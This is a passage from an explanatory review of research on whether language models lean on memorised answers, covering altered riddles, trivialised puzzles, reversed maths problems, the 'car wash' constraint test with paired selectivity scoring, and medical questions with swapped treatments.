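Models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of the genuine ones, with a rank correlation of 0.88. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high.

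Models do worse on an altered riddle when they recall the original better, which is stronger evidence of memory than the 34-point gap in accuracy. The gap could also arise because the altered riddles are badly worded or because models tend to favour clever answers, but neither would explain this pattern. General ability wouldn't explain it either, since a more capable model should recall more text and also solve more of both versions. Reliance on a memorised answer would explain it, because that answer is right for the original and usually wrong for the altered riddle.

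The result is a correlation, because the researchers couldn't control what each model had memorised, although the analysis allows for some models and some riddles being harder overall. The effect is also modest. If a model solves an altered riddle half the time, multiplying its odds of success by 0.76 lowers that rate to about 43%. A model that has memorised a riddle also doesn't always give the old answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 86% of the altered ones, compared with 35% for Claude Opus 4.6.

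The check also measures memory of the question rather than the answer. Qwen3.5 reproduced only one riddle almost word for word, but it paraphrased many others closely and solved 74% of the genuine riddles.

### Does the question invite a trick?

People ask "How is this possible?" about things that seem impossible. It is an odd question to ask about a cowboy leaving on Monday, so a helpful listener may start looking for a hidden puzzle. One could also object that expecting a trick is a reasonable bet if nearly every question that sounds like a riddle has one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still failed to check whether the content called for a trick.

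The human results partly answer the objection, because people who read the same words gave non-literal explanations for only 11.6% of the altered riddles. However, the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the comparison is between models that had often memorised the original and people who mostly hadn't. People who know the riddle about the horse called Sunday might make the same mistake, and testing them would show whether the failure is specific to language models.

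The phrase can't be the whole explanation, because only nine of the 30 altered riddles ask how something is possible. Seven end with "What am I?" and the rest vary. The prompt also called the items word problems, not riddles. Separate scores for the nine would show how much the phrase contributes.

Another possible explanation is that the models answered without extended reasoning. The paper states that no response used it, but the researchers explicitly switched it off only for Qwen3.5, whose reasoning responses kept timing out, and left the other models on their default settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are reasoning models, so they may have reasoned before they answered. That could explain part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead, though Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 47% of the altered riddles. Clearer evidence on reasoning dates from 2025.

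### Hard puzzles made trivial

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, applied the same idea to 97 well-known logic and maths puzzles. They made each one trivial with a small edit and called the results *unpuzzles*. The models they tested included several with extended reasoning.

One puzzle describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? The answer is no:

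1. For all of them to become maroon, say, purple and yellow must both reach zero, so at some point those two numbers must be equal.
2. A meeting lowers two of the numbers by one and raises the third by two. The difference between any two colours therefore stays the same or changes by three.
3. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4. None is a multiple of three, so none can ever become zero.

The unpuzzle changes 13 to 15. There are now as many purple chameleons as yellow ones, so they can pair off and all turn maroon. The answer becomes yes, and the solution no longer needs the argument about threes.

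A model might fail the unpuzzle because it can't reason about chameleons that change colour. To test this, the researchers rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting with the same logic. The chameleons became fans of three football clubs, two of which had equal support. The rewritten problem works as a neutral control because it is equally easy but no longer resembles the famous one.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
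|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | On | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | On | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | On | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | On | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | On | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model scored higher in the new setting, by 5 to 19 points, so the familiar wording itself seems to lower scores somewhat. With 64 items, though, a difference of 5 points is only about three puzzles. For o1, changing the setting recovered 9 of the 27 points between the original and the unpuzzle. The other 18 need another explanation, such as a real difficulty with the edited problem or an advantage from having memorised the original.

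Extended reasoning doesn't have a consistent effect here. o3, which scored best on the unpuzzles, showed no drop on these 64, but on all 97 its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. The larger set includes puzzles that ask for a strategy, which a model can't solve by guessing a number or "yes". The closest comparison of reasoning on and off is between the two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reasoning version did worse on the unpuzzles, but it trailed by about the same amount in the new setting, so memory of the originals can't be the main reason for the gap.

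The researchers selected items in a way that exaggerates the effect. They told the people writing unpuzzles to check that large models still gave the old solution, and to try another edit if the models didn't. For the control, a model rewrote each unpuzzle in a new setting, and the researchers kept the rewrite only if that model could solve it. Both filters widen the gap between unpuzzles and controls, so the table gives no fair estimate of how often models fail on trivial puzzles in general.

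The written solutions give more direct evidence. Four annotators found material carried over from the original puzzle in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions, 38 of o1's and 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Twenty-two of o1's solutions were nearly identical to the original puzzle's solution and reached a wrong answer. Six others reached a right answer despite the carried-over material. On the chameleon unpuzzle, for instance, o1 found that the argument about threes no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and answered yes. The lack of that obstacle doesn't prove that the chameleons can all become maroon, so o1's reasoning was wrong even though its answer was correct, an error that a test scoring only final answers would have missed.

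### Variants whose new answer is disputable

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (October 2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Each variant was meant to keep the reasoning structure but change the answer. Three people marked the responses of six closed models. The reasoning model o3 scored highest at 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 54.4%, while GPT-4o scored 29.5%.

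The researchers present the 30-point difference between o3 and GPT-4o as a comparison of thinking with non-thinking, but it can't isolate the effect of extended reasoning because the models also differ in other ways. o3's result does show that a reasoning model of that year could still fail on two variants in five.

Some of those failures depend on a debatable answer key. In a classic puzzle, three ants sit on the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. The chance that two of them collide is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the expected answer is 0. Several models answered 3/4, and one wrote that it had read the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". Models similarly treated the minus signs in Aarnes and Setty's claims as typing errors. It's hard to say whether a model that reinterprets an odd sentence has misread it or made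 a sensible guess about what the writer meant.

In another variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting any fur wet. The familiar answer is that the river is frozen, which doesn't fit the hot weather. The expected answer is that the dog is bald. Because this answer is also a trick, a model that misses it may have stuck to the old answer or may just have failed to think of the new one. Results on the altered riddles of 2026 are easier to interpret because most of those riddles have obvious answers.

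The researchers also tried a longer prompt that told the model not to rely on memorised solutions or unstated assumptions, and to check its answer against the question. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points in five small open models. Because the prompt combined several instructions, it isn't clear which helped.

### New numbers in school maths problems

Changing the numbers in a maths problem avoids most arguments about the right answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made this method widely known. It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into templates. Software then filled in different names and numbers to produce 50 new sets. Most models scored lower on the new sets than on the original 100, and many readers took this as evidence that the models had memorised the originals.

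The dispute since then has been about statistics. The authors tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score, and found a significant difference for nearly every model. Their test treated the original score as exact, though it comes from only 100 questions. A model that could solve 85% of all such problems would typically score three or four points above or below 85% on any particular set of 100. Critics argued for a test that accounts for the uncertainty in both scores. The authors replied that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point.

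*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (May 2026) reports a reanalysis of 20 models with a method that accounts for the structure of the data. Eight models individually showed a significant difference, one of them barely. Chance alone would produce about one in 20, so the effect is probably real for some models. All eight are small open models, such as Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. This finding is much weaker than the original claim and provides no evidence about current frontier models.

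As with the base-9 sums, even a clear drop in accuracy wouldn't show that models had repeated memorised answers, since the changed numbers might have been harder to work with.

### Turning a problem round

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (May 2026), in *REVERSEMATH*, counted how often models' wrong answers were the memorised ones. Their software hides one number in a known problem, supplies the original answer as a fact, and asks for the hidden number. Here is an invented example:

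| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A baker fills 5 trays with 7 rolls each. How many rolls are there? | 35 |
| Reversed | A baker puts 35 rolls on 5 trays, the same number on each. How many rolls are on a tray? | 7 |

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, writes the reversed problem in natural wording and then tries to solve it. The software keeps the problem only if the solution matches the hidden number. The researchers tested 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, some built for extended reasoning, on six sets of problems.

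Reversal made some problems harder and others easier. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 56.8% to 37.5%. On the 2025 problems, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy rose from 16.4% to 43.6%. These two sets contain only 28 reversed problems each, and a cap on response length may have cut off some reasoning models' answers. The change in accuracy therefore can't measure memorisation.

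The *anchoring rate* is measured on problems that a model solved in the original form but got wrong after reversal. It is the share of those wrong answers that repeat the original answer, which is 35 in the example. The rate ranged from 0.7% on AIME 2024 to 3.7% on grade-school problems in Swahili, and was 1.7% on the same kind of problems in English. So at least 96% of the new errors did not repeat the original answer.

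Zhao and colleagues argue that many of the failures on grade-school problems come from attraction to the original answer, but these rates don't support that claim. Elsewhere in the paper they call their evidence of memorisation suggestive rather than conclusive, which seems more accurate.

Even the few repeated answers, such as 35, may have been copied from the prompt, because the reversed problem states the original answer. The paper's comparison gives some reason to suspect this kind of confusion. On the same GSM8K problems, 1.4% of all answers to the reversed versions matched the original answer, compared with 1.8% for the GSM-Symbolic versions, which have new numbers. The rate was 5.7% when the software skipped the rewriting and added the new question to the old text. That text still contained the original question, so a model could give the original answer by answering it.

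A few cases are harder to explain. In one, the original answer was 20 and the reversed answer was −1. The model's response contained a correct calculation of −1, an objection that the quantity couldn't be negative, and then a false calculation that ended in 20. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't justify an answer of 20.

The low anchoring rate doesn't contradict the riddle results, because a memorised answer is easier to reuse in a riddle than in a reversed maths problem. A riddle's answer is a short phrase that a model can recall whole, and the altered version looks almost the same as the original. The question in a reversed maths problem is visibly different, and models usually work through it in steps. A model may also have memorised a method rather than a number, as o1 did with the chameleons, and the anchoring rate doesn't capture that.

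## The car wash question and its reversed version

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk, even though he needed to bring the car. The post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), and people soon began to use the question as a test.

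The car wash question can mislead a model through a rule of thumb, that people walk short distances, rather than through one remembered answer, as an altered riddle can. The prompt doesn't state the fact that overrides the rule. Unlike most of the earlier tests, this one therefore requires the model to draw on general knowledge from memory to answer correctly.

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to each model at default settings, with a forced choice between driving and walking. On a single run, 11 of the 53 models chose to drive. Over ten runs per model, only five chose to drive every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 71.5% chose to drive. In a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 model votes were still for walking.

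### "Drive" for the wrong reason

Two of the 11 models that passed the single run were Sonar and Sonar Pro, from the search company Perplexity. Both recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and walking 50 metres therefore pollutes more than driving. The answer was right, but the argument was unrelated to the car being needed at the car wash. When Wunderlich repeated the test, Sonar gave the same argument ten times and recommended walking each time.

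A model could also say "drive" because it prefers whichever option seems safer. If you drive, you can still decide not to wash the car, but if you walk, you may have to go back for it. A model with this preference would answer every question of this kind correctly without working out what the errand requires.

A third possible reason is that the question has been widely discussed online since February 2026, so newer models may have learned the answer from those discussions. Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, raises this possibility for Anthropic's models, which did well in his tests of consumer chatbots in May. In the same tests, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all said walk, in identical words, with extended reasoning off, and all except GPT-5.4 said drive with it on. These were mostly single runs, so they are only weak evidence that reasoning helps. They also can't show whether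 the models that said drive had noticed anything about the car.

Changing the errand helps separate these explanations. Suppose the user is going to the same car wash to buy a gift card. The user no longer needs the car there, so walking is the sensible choice.

| What the model goes by | Going to wash the car | Going to buy a gift card |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the errand needs the car | Drive | Walk |
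| Distance alone | Walk | Walk |
| A preference for the safer option | Drive | Drive |
| A remembered answer to the famous question | Drive | Drive |

Only the first model gets both right. The last two apply a constraint that isn't there, an error that the original question can't reveal. This *over-application* does little harm in the gift-card case, because someone who drives 50 metres still gets the card. In another reversed question, the object to be carried upstairs is a desk lamp rather than a 500-pound safe, and a user who followed a model's advice to hire movers would waste money.

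### Selectivity

Li and colleagues used such reversed questions throughout *The Model Says Walk*. They call the unstated requirement a hidden constraint. The *constrained choice* is the option that satisfies it, here driving. Let *p*ᴀ be the rate at which a model makes the constrained choice when the constraint applies, and *p*ʀ the rate when an edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity is the difference:

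*S* = *p*ᴀ − *p*ʀ

A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that drives exactly when the car is needed scores 1.

Most tests of this kind report only *p*ᴀ, the accuracy on questions where the constraint applies. Comparing it with the average accuracy over both versions shows how far it can mislead. In the reversed version the other choice is correct, so accuracy there is 1 − *p*ʀ, and the average is

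*B* = (*p*ᴀ + 1 − *p*ʀ) / 2 = (1 + *S*) / 2

Subtracting this from the one-sided accuracy gives

*p*ᴀ − *B* = (*p*ᴀ + *p*ʀ − 1) / 2

One-sided accuracy is therefore too high whenever *p*ᴀ + *p*ʀ is greater than one, which means that the model makes the constrained choice in more than half of all the questions, although that choice is right in exactly half. One-sided accuracy is too low if the model makes that choice less than half the time.

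On CORE-100, the most careful of the three experiments below, Claude Opus 4.6 made the constrained choice every time the constraint applied and 18% of the time when it didn't. Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its one-sided score of 100% overstates its average accuracy of 91% by nine points. It ranks first of ten models on the one-sided score and fourth on selectivity.

Selectivity equals *a* + *b* − 1, where *a* and *b* are the accuracies on the two versions. This is also the lower limit for pair accuracy given at the start. For Claude Opus 4.6, the lower and upper limits are equal, so its pair accuracy must also be about 82%.

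### A constraint that shifts the decision

The first experiment tested whether the need for the car settles the decision or merely influences it. Li and colleagues used seven open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. They ended each prompt with a marker for the final answer and read off the probabilities of the two possible answers, so the models wrote no reasoning first. The score is

*s* = log *P*(walk) − log *P*(drive)

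which is positive when the model favours walking. They measured it at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For a control, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, for which nobody needs a car.

The table gives the shortest distance tested at which each model favoured driving.

| Model | To the car wash | To the coffee shop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 m | 1 km |
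| Qwen3-14B | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 km | Never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m |

If the need to have the car at the car wash determined the models' choice, every model would favour driving at every distance, but only GPT-OSS-120B did. For the other six, that need had much the same effect as making the trip longer.

The scores for the two errands fell with distance in a similar way, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, but the car wash scores were lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 depending on the model. Roughly, then,

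*s*(car wash) ≈ *s*(coffee shop) − *k*

where *k* is a fixed amount for each model. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 8.4 for a coffee shop 10 metres away and 4.9 for a car wash at the same distance. It therefore gave walking odds of about 4,400 to 1 for the coffee and 134 to 1 for the car wash. The errand cut the odds by a factor of 33, which is a strong reaction, but walking was still by far the likelier answer. At two kilometres the model favoured driving, and a test that used only that distance would have credited it with noticing that the car was needed.

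The correlations alone are not strong evidence, because any two scores that fall with distance will correlate. Even a model that reasoned correctly about the problem might favour driving slightly more at ten kilometres than at ten metres. The better evidence is that six of the models changed their answer with distance, even though distance shouldn't affect the answer.

GPT-OSS-120B's success also looks fragile. It only weakly preferred walking to the coffee shop 10 metres away, at 0.9, so a modest shift was enough to reverse that preference. When the errand was replacing a flat tyre at a nearby tyre shop, which also requires the car, it again favoured walking at 10 metres and chose driving on only four of six wordings of the standard question.

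These scores are a poor guide to what a model would advise after reasoning in writing. GPT-OSS-20B's scores favoured walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, which the model would probably not recommend if it reasoned in writing first. The researchers also tried to compare the effects of the errand and the distance by rewriting each phrase in turn. Distance usually had more effect, but the ratio of its effect to the errand's ranged from 0.5 to 38 depending on the model and the edit. They treat the result as only a rough ranking because one edit changed 100 metres to 100 kilometres, a much bigger change than replacing a car wash with coffee.

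In two other sweeps, a similar shift was often large enough to produce right answers throughout. When a cheaper shop couldn't provide the service the user needed, five of six models rejected it at every price. When the user had to get a heavy purchase home, four of six rejected carrying it at every distance. A model may therefore do better on one kind of constraint than another because the competing habit is weaker there, even if it reasons the same way about both.

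### Five hundred prompts

The second experiment uses HOB, a set of 500 prompts covering five kinds of constraint. These concern whether something that must be at the destination will be there (as with the car), whether the chosen means can do the job, whether a precondition holds, whether a business offers the service, and whether a step or opening time allows the plan. The set includes 142 questions in which a constraint applies and 141 rewrites that remove it. Li and colleagues sampled 14 models ten times on each prompt.

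On average, the models were right 84% of the time when the constraint applied and 74% when it didn't. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89% and 63%, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 71% and 87%. GPT-OSS-120B ranks last of the 14 models on one-sided accuracy, well behind Claude Opus 4.6, but its selectivity is higher, at 0.58 against 0.52. Its *p*ᴀ + *p*ʀ is below one, so the one-sided score makes it look worse than it is.

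Questions about presence were the hardest, with an average accuracy of 62%, compared with 82% to 93% for the other four kinds. On 19 scenarios with three versions of the misleading cue, average accuracy rose from 70% with a strong cue to 84% with a weak one. This increase is only limited evidence that the cue distracts models from the constraint, because the weak cue in the car wash scenario is a distance of about two miles. Most people would drive that far anyway, so a model could get this version right without taking the car into account.

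### What counts as a minimal edit

The gift-card question in HOB changes more than the purpose of the trip. The original mentions a road trip the next day, and the rewrite mentions a friend's birthday. A model that changes its answer may therefore have reacted to the birthday rather than to the new purpose. Only four of the 100 pairs in the audit mentioned at the start were minimal, and across all 100 the two versions differed in length by an average of ten words.

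For the third experiment, CORE-100, Li and colleagues rebuilt the scenarios under stricter rules. An invented pair in this style asks whether to carry a sofa home from a shop 100 metres away or hire a van, and then replaces "sofa" with "cushion". The main rules are:

- The edit changes one fact that bears on the decision and leaves the goal, the two options and the answer format alone.
- The versions meet the audit's limits on length and similarity. On average they differ in length by a quarter of a word and share 93% of their characters.
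- The edit reverses the action that people prefer.
- The order of the options varies between scenarios, so a habit of picking the first one can't help.

Each scenario has two more versions. One states the constraint outright, for example by adding that the sofa is too heavy to carry. The other adds a clause of the same length and grammatical form to control for the extra words.

There were twenty raters, and five of them chose an action for each version. No rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the preferred action, both with and without the constraint. Two other people then compared the versions side by side and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, the researchers kept 100 and excluded 24. Once they had enough, they dropped the other 17, which had failed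 the last round. Several of the excluded scenarios rested on false assumptions, such as that household bleach is unsuitable for swimming pools or that jewellers don't replace watch batteries.

The raters were not a fully independent check, because the same people served in all three rounds and saw revised versions of 40 scenarios they had already rated. They also found the reversed questions less natural than the originals, with average ratings of 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 compared with 4.0 to 4.2. People rarely ask whether to hire a van to move a cushion, for example, and a model might assume that such an odd question has a reason behind it. The raters still made the constrained choice in only 10% of the reversed questions, so the oddness seldom misled people.

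### Ten models on CORE-100

In July 2026 Li and colleagues ran each of the 400 prompts seven times on each of ten models, leaving extended reasoning at each provider's default setting. They set the sampling temperature of the two Claude models by hand, so those two probably ran without it.

| Model | Constrained choice when the constraint applies | Constrained choice when it doesn't | Selectivity | One-sided rank | Rank by selectivity |
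|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 2= | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 9 | 8 |
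| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 10 | 10 |

One-sided accuracy overstates the performance of all ten models by 4 to 11 points. The raters' selectivity was 0.87, about the same as the best model's, but this figure is inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep.

I wouldn't put much weight on the order at the top, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ in selectivity by the equivalent of one scenario in 100, and their one-sided scores differ by even less. The pattern of failures is a more robust finding. Taking each model's most common answer to each version gives 1,000 pairs of answers. In 720 the model switched correctly, in 216 it made the constrained choice both times, and in 62 it made the plain choice both times. Over-application was more than three times as common as missing a constraint,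 and a one-sided test would have detected only the rarer error. All 19 of Claude Opus 4.6's failures were over-applications.

GPT-5.4 made both kinds of error. It chose correctly in only 47% of the questions where something had to be present at the destination, but in all of the questions with any other kind of constraint. It also acted as if there were a constraint 31% of the time when there was none. Neither problem is visible in its one-sided accuracy of 92%.

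Stating the constraint outright raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. The control clause made almost no difference. These two models evidently could apply the constraint when it was stated but had trouble inferring it unprompted.

### A grader with the wrong answer key

CORE-100 requires a choice between two labelled options, so a simple program can mark the answers. HOB allows free-form advice, which Li and colleagues marked with a language model, Qwen3-32B. Two people re-marked 300 of the responses and agreed with the model less often on the reversed questions (87% and 75%) than on the other versions (89% or more).

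In a further test, GPT-5.4 marked 480 CORE-100 answers that the program had already marked. With neutral instructions, it agreed with the program on all 480. In another condition, its instructions described the scenario's constraint as it appeared in the original version of the question. GPT-5.4 then agreed with the program on all 360 answers to the versions that contained the constraint, but on only 25 of 120 answers to the reversed ones. A grader told that the car must be at the car wash will mark "walk" wrong even when the user only wants a gift card.

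HOB's own grader received a note that the constraint was gone, so these figures don't measure the error in HOB. But an experimenter who adds reversed questions to an existing test could easily keep the old grading notes. Correct answers would then count as errors, and the models would seem to over-apply constraints much more than they do.

### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

In the February study, Jo looked for instructions that would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer correctly. Given only the question, the model scored 0 out of 20. Adding facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised the score to 6. A framework called STAR, which makes the model write down the situation, task, action and result before concluding, raised it to 17. Combining STAR with the user's details and further background raised it to 20.

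Jo's explanation is that writing down the task brings the car to the model's attention. The responses partly support this, since the task line was about getting the car there in all 17 correct ones and about the person in the three wrong ones. But Jo never asked a reversed question. A prompt that made the model recommend driving for any errand at a car wash would also have scored 20 out of 20.

A March follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended reasoning. With the short STAR prompt, the model correctly answered "drive" in all 100 trials. When Jo placed the same STAR instructions inside the 60-line prompt of a commercial interview-coaching product, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The longer prompt also included an instruction to lead with specifics, which Jo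 suspects made the model commit to an answer before reasoning. In one informal trial, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk" and then explained that the car had to be there.

The follow-up didn't include the bare question, so it can't separate the effect of STAR on the perfect score from that of the newer model. It does contain direct evidence that answering "drive" is a poor sign of noticing that the car has to be at the car wash. In the condition with six correct answers, a text search found this requirement mentioned in only two of them, and also in five responses that didn't count as recommending driving.

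*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that is also one-sided. Its 1,145 requests are all built around impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with added numbers that could lead a model to calculate an answer. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, objected properly to 55%, and GPT-5.5 to 46%. The researchers selected requests that made a model fail, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use. They report that simple changes to the prompt closed much of the gap, but a prompt that makes a model look for a flaw in everything would also raise the score. The test would need similar requests with workable plans to show whether these changes also cause false objections.

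Li and colleagues did measure both sides. They put one of four instructions before the CORE-100 questions and tested four models. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points.

| Model | Added instruction | Constrained choice when the constraint applies | Constrained choice when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Break the goal into steps | +3.3 | −0.9 | +4.1 |
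| GPT-5.4 | List the necessary conditions | +0.4 | +4.9 | −4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Break the goal into steps | −5.4 | +0.2 | −5.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Imagine the main resource is missing | −0.3 | +30.8 | −31.1 |

The 12 comparisons planned in advance did not include the instruction in the last row. Of those 12, only the one in the first row showed a clear improvement after correction for the number of tests. The last row shows that an instruction can do serious damage that a test using only questions with a constraint would miss. DeepSeek R1 did almost as well as before on those questions, but made the constrained choice far more often on questions without a constraint.

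The researchers conclude that apparent fixes from prompting mostly disappear under paired scoring, but their own results on HOB complicate this. Listing the necessary conditions raised the share of HOB prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times by 11 points when the constraint applied and by 12 when it didn't. Scoring those questions in pairs would not have removed the gain. It disappeared only on CORE-100, which also has closer edits, a forced choice and no model as grader, and any of these could be responsible. Some cases also left little room for improvement, since Claude Opus 4.6 already made the right choice every time the constraint applied. The researchers tested only one wording of each instruction, so a different one might have worked better.

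## Swapped treatments and patient details in medical questions

When answering medical questions, a language model may give outdated advice if it ignores a new trial, or endorse something dangerous if it relies on a corrupted one. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested the second risk with MedCounterFact, a dataset released in January 2026.

### Real trials with a different treatment

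MedCounterFact starts from 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative, such as a placebo. Each comes with an average of about two reports of the randomised trials that expert reviewers used to answer it. The right answer is that the outcome is higher, lower or no different with the treatment, but the models could also answer "uncertain".

GPT-5-mini replaced the treatment throughout the question and the trial reports and left everything else, including the results, unchanged. In one example, heroin replaces a breast cancer drug, so the trials now report good results from heroin. There were four kinds of substitute. The last column of the table suggests how a careful reader might react and is not part of the dataset.

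| Substitute | Examples | Questions | Possible reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented word | blirbex, blazik | 203 | This is probably a new drug |
| Real treatment for something else | penicillin, insulin | 203 | Surprising, but possible |
| Everyday object | bowling ball, SIM card | 203 | Something is wrong with the text |
| Poison or illegal drug | mustard gas, heroin | 200 | The text is wrong, or the claim is dangerous |

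The last group is smaller because GPT-5-mini refused to write three of the items. That leaves 809 altered questions in total.

The researchers tested nine models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with extended reasoning at its default setting, and OLMo-3-7B-Think and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B are built for it. The other five, including Llama 4 Maverick and two sizes of Llama 3.1, lack extended reasoning, but the prompts asked all nine models to think step by step.

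The main measure is the *evidence adherence rate*, the share of responses that match the experts' answer to the original question. A model that treats heroin like any other trial drug should match that answer as often after the swap as before. A model that always answered "no difference" would score 46%, so the rate is useful mainly for comparing the original and altered versions.

When the prompt contained no trials, the substitutes lowered adherence and made "uncertain" answers more common. When it contained the trials, adherence hardly changed for any of the four kinds of substitute. Even when the researchers told the models to be sceptical and to question whether claims were plausible, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers rose by as much as 13 percentage points on average for any kind of substitute. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and neither extended reasoning nor medical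 training made a clear difference.

The small differences between substitutes are odd. Under the sceptical prompt, "uncertain" answers became somewhat more common for poisons and misplaced treatments but hardly more common for everyday objects, even though the models' written reasoning showed the most signs of detecting a problem with those objects. With poisons, up to 80% of responses to prompts with trials showed no such sign.

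One reason may be that models treat an absurd word as a label for something else. In a trial of pain relief for children with ear infections, Qwen2.5-7B wrote "hammer (ibuprofen)" and answered that it worked better than a placebo. This conclusion is reasonable for ibuprofen and doesn't mean the model accepted hammers as painkillers.

The design also can't fully distinguish answers based on the prompt from answers based on memory, because the expected answer is the same before and after the swap. A model that recognised a trial and recalled its result would score as well as one that read the altered text. GPT-5-mini seems to have done something like this when asked, without any trials in the prompt, whether mustard gas reduces the transmission of HIV from mother to child. It said the risk was lower and cited the benefits of zidovudine, which is probably the drug that mustard gas replaced.

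Mo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to distinguish everyday objects from treatments using Qwen2.5-7B's internal representations. After about six mentions of "toaster" in the altered trials, the classifier labelled the word a treatment. It did not do so when the word was scattered among unrelated sentences from trials. The result covers one word in one model and, as with the logit lens, doesn't show that the model uses the information.

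### Faithfulness against safety

The heroin answer, "higher", is correct if the task is to report what the supplied trials found. But the model has failed by another standard described at the start, that it should catch false statements, and someone who acted on the answer could be harmed.

Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually follow the supplied text. But they object that a health professional would question such improbable evidence, while the models seem to have no threshold for doing so. They conclude that models arguably put too much weight on faithfulness.

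There is a good case for following the stated evidence. The questions are about how outcomes compared in the studies, not what a patient should take. A tool for summarising trials should report results that contradict what it learned in training, or it will fail whenever a trial overturns accepted practice. Accepting the evidence is plainly right for the invented words, because the names of new drugs also look like nonsense.

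The prompt that generated the list of poisons gave heroin, arsenic and cyanide as examples, but the first two also have medical uses. British doctors prescribe heroin, under the name diamorphine, for severe pain, and arsenic trioxide is a standard treatment for one type of leukaemia. The researchers partly dealt with this by adding "toxic dose" to substances whose overdoses are known to be life-threatening.

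This defence doesn't work for bowling balls, because an error in the text is far more likely than a successful trial. A useful assistant should point out the likely error even when asked only for a summary.

A response can satisfy both standards by reporting what the trials state and adding a warning. In one case a model noted that cocaine "would not be used" in HIV treatment and questioned the article's reliability. The adherence rate counts only the final label, so it can't show whether an answer included such a warning. The multiple-choice format also had no label for evidence that looks false, because "uncertain" covered only imprecise or missing data. The lack of warnings in the written reasoning therefore supports the researchers' concern better than the high adherence does.

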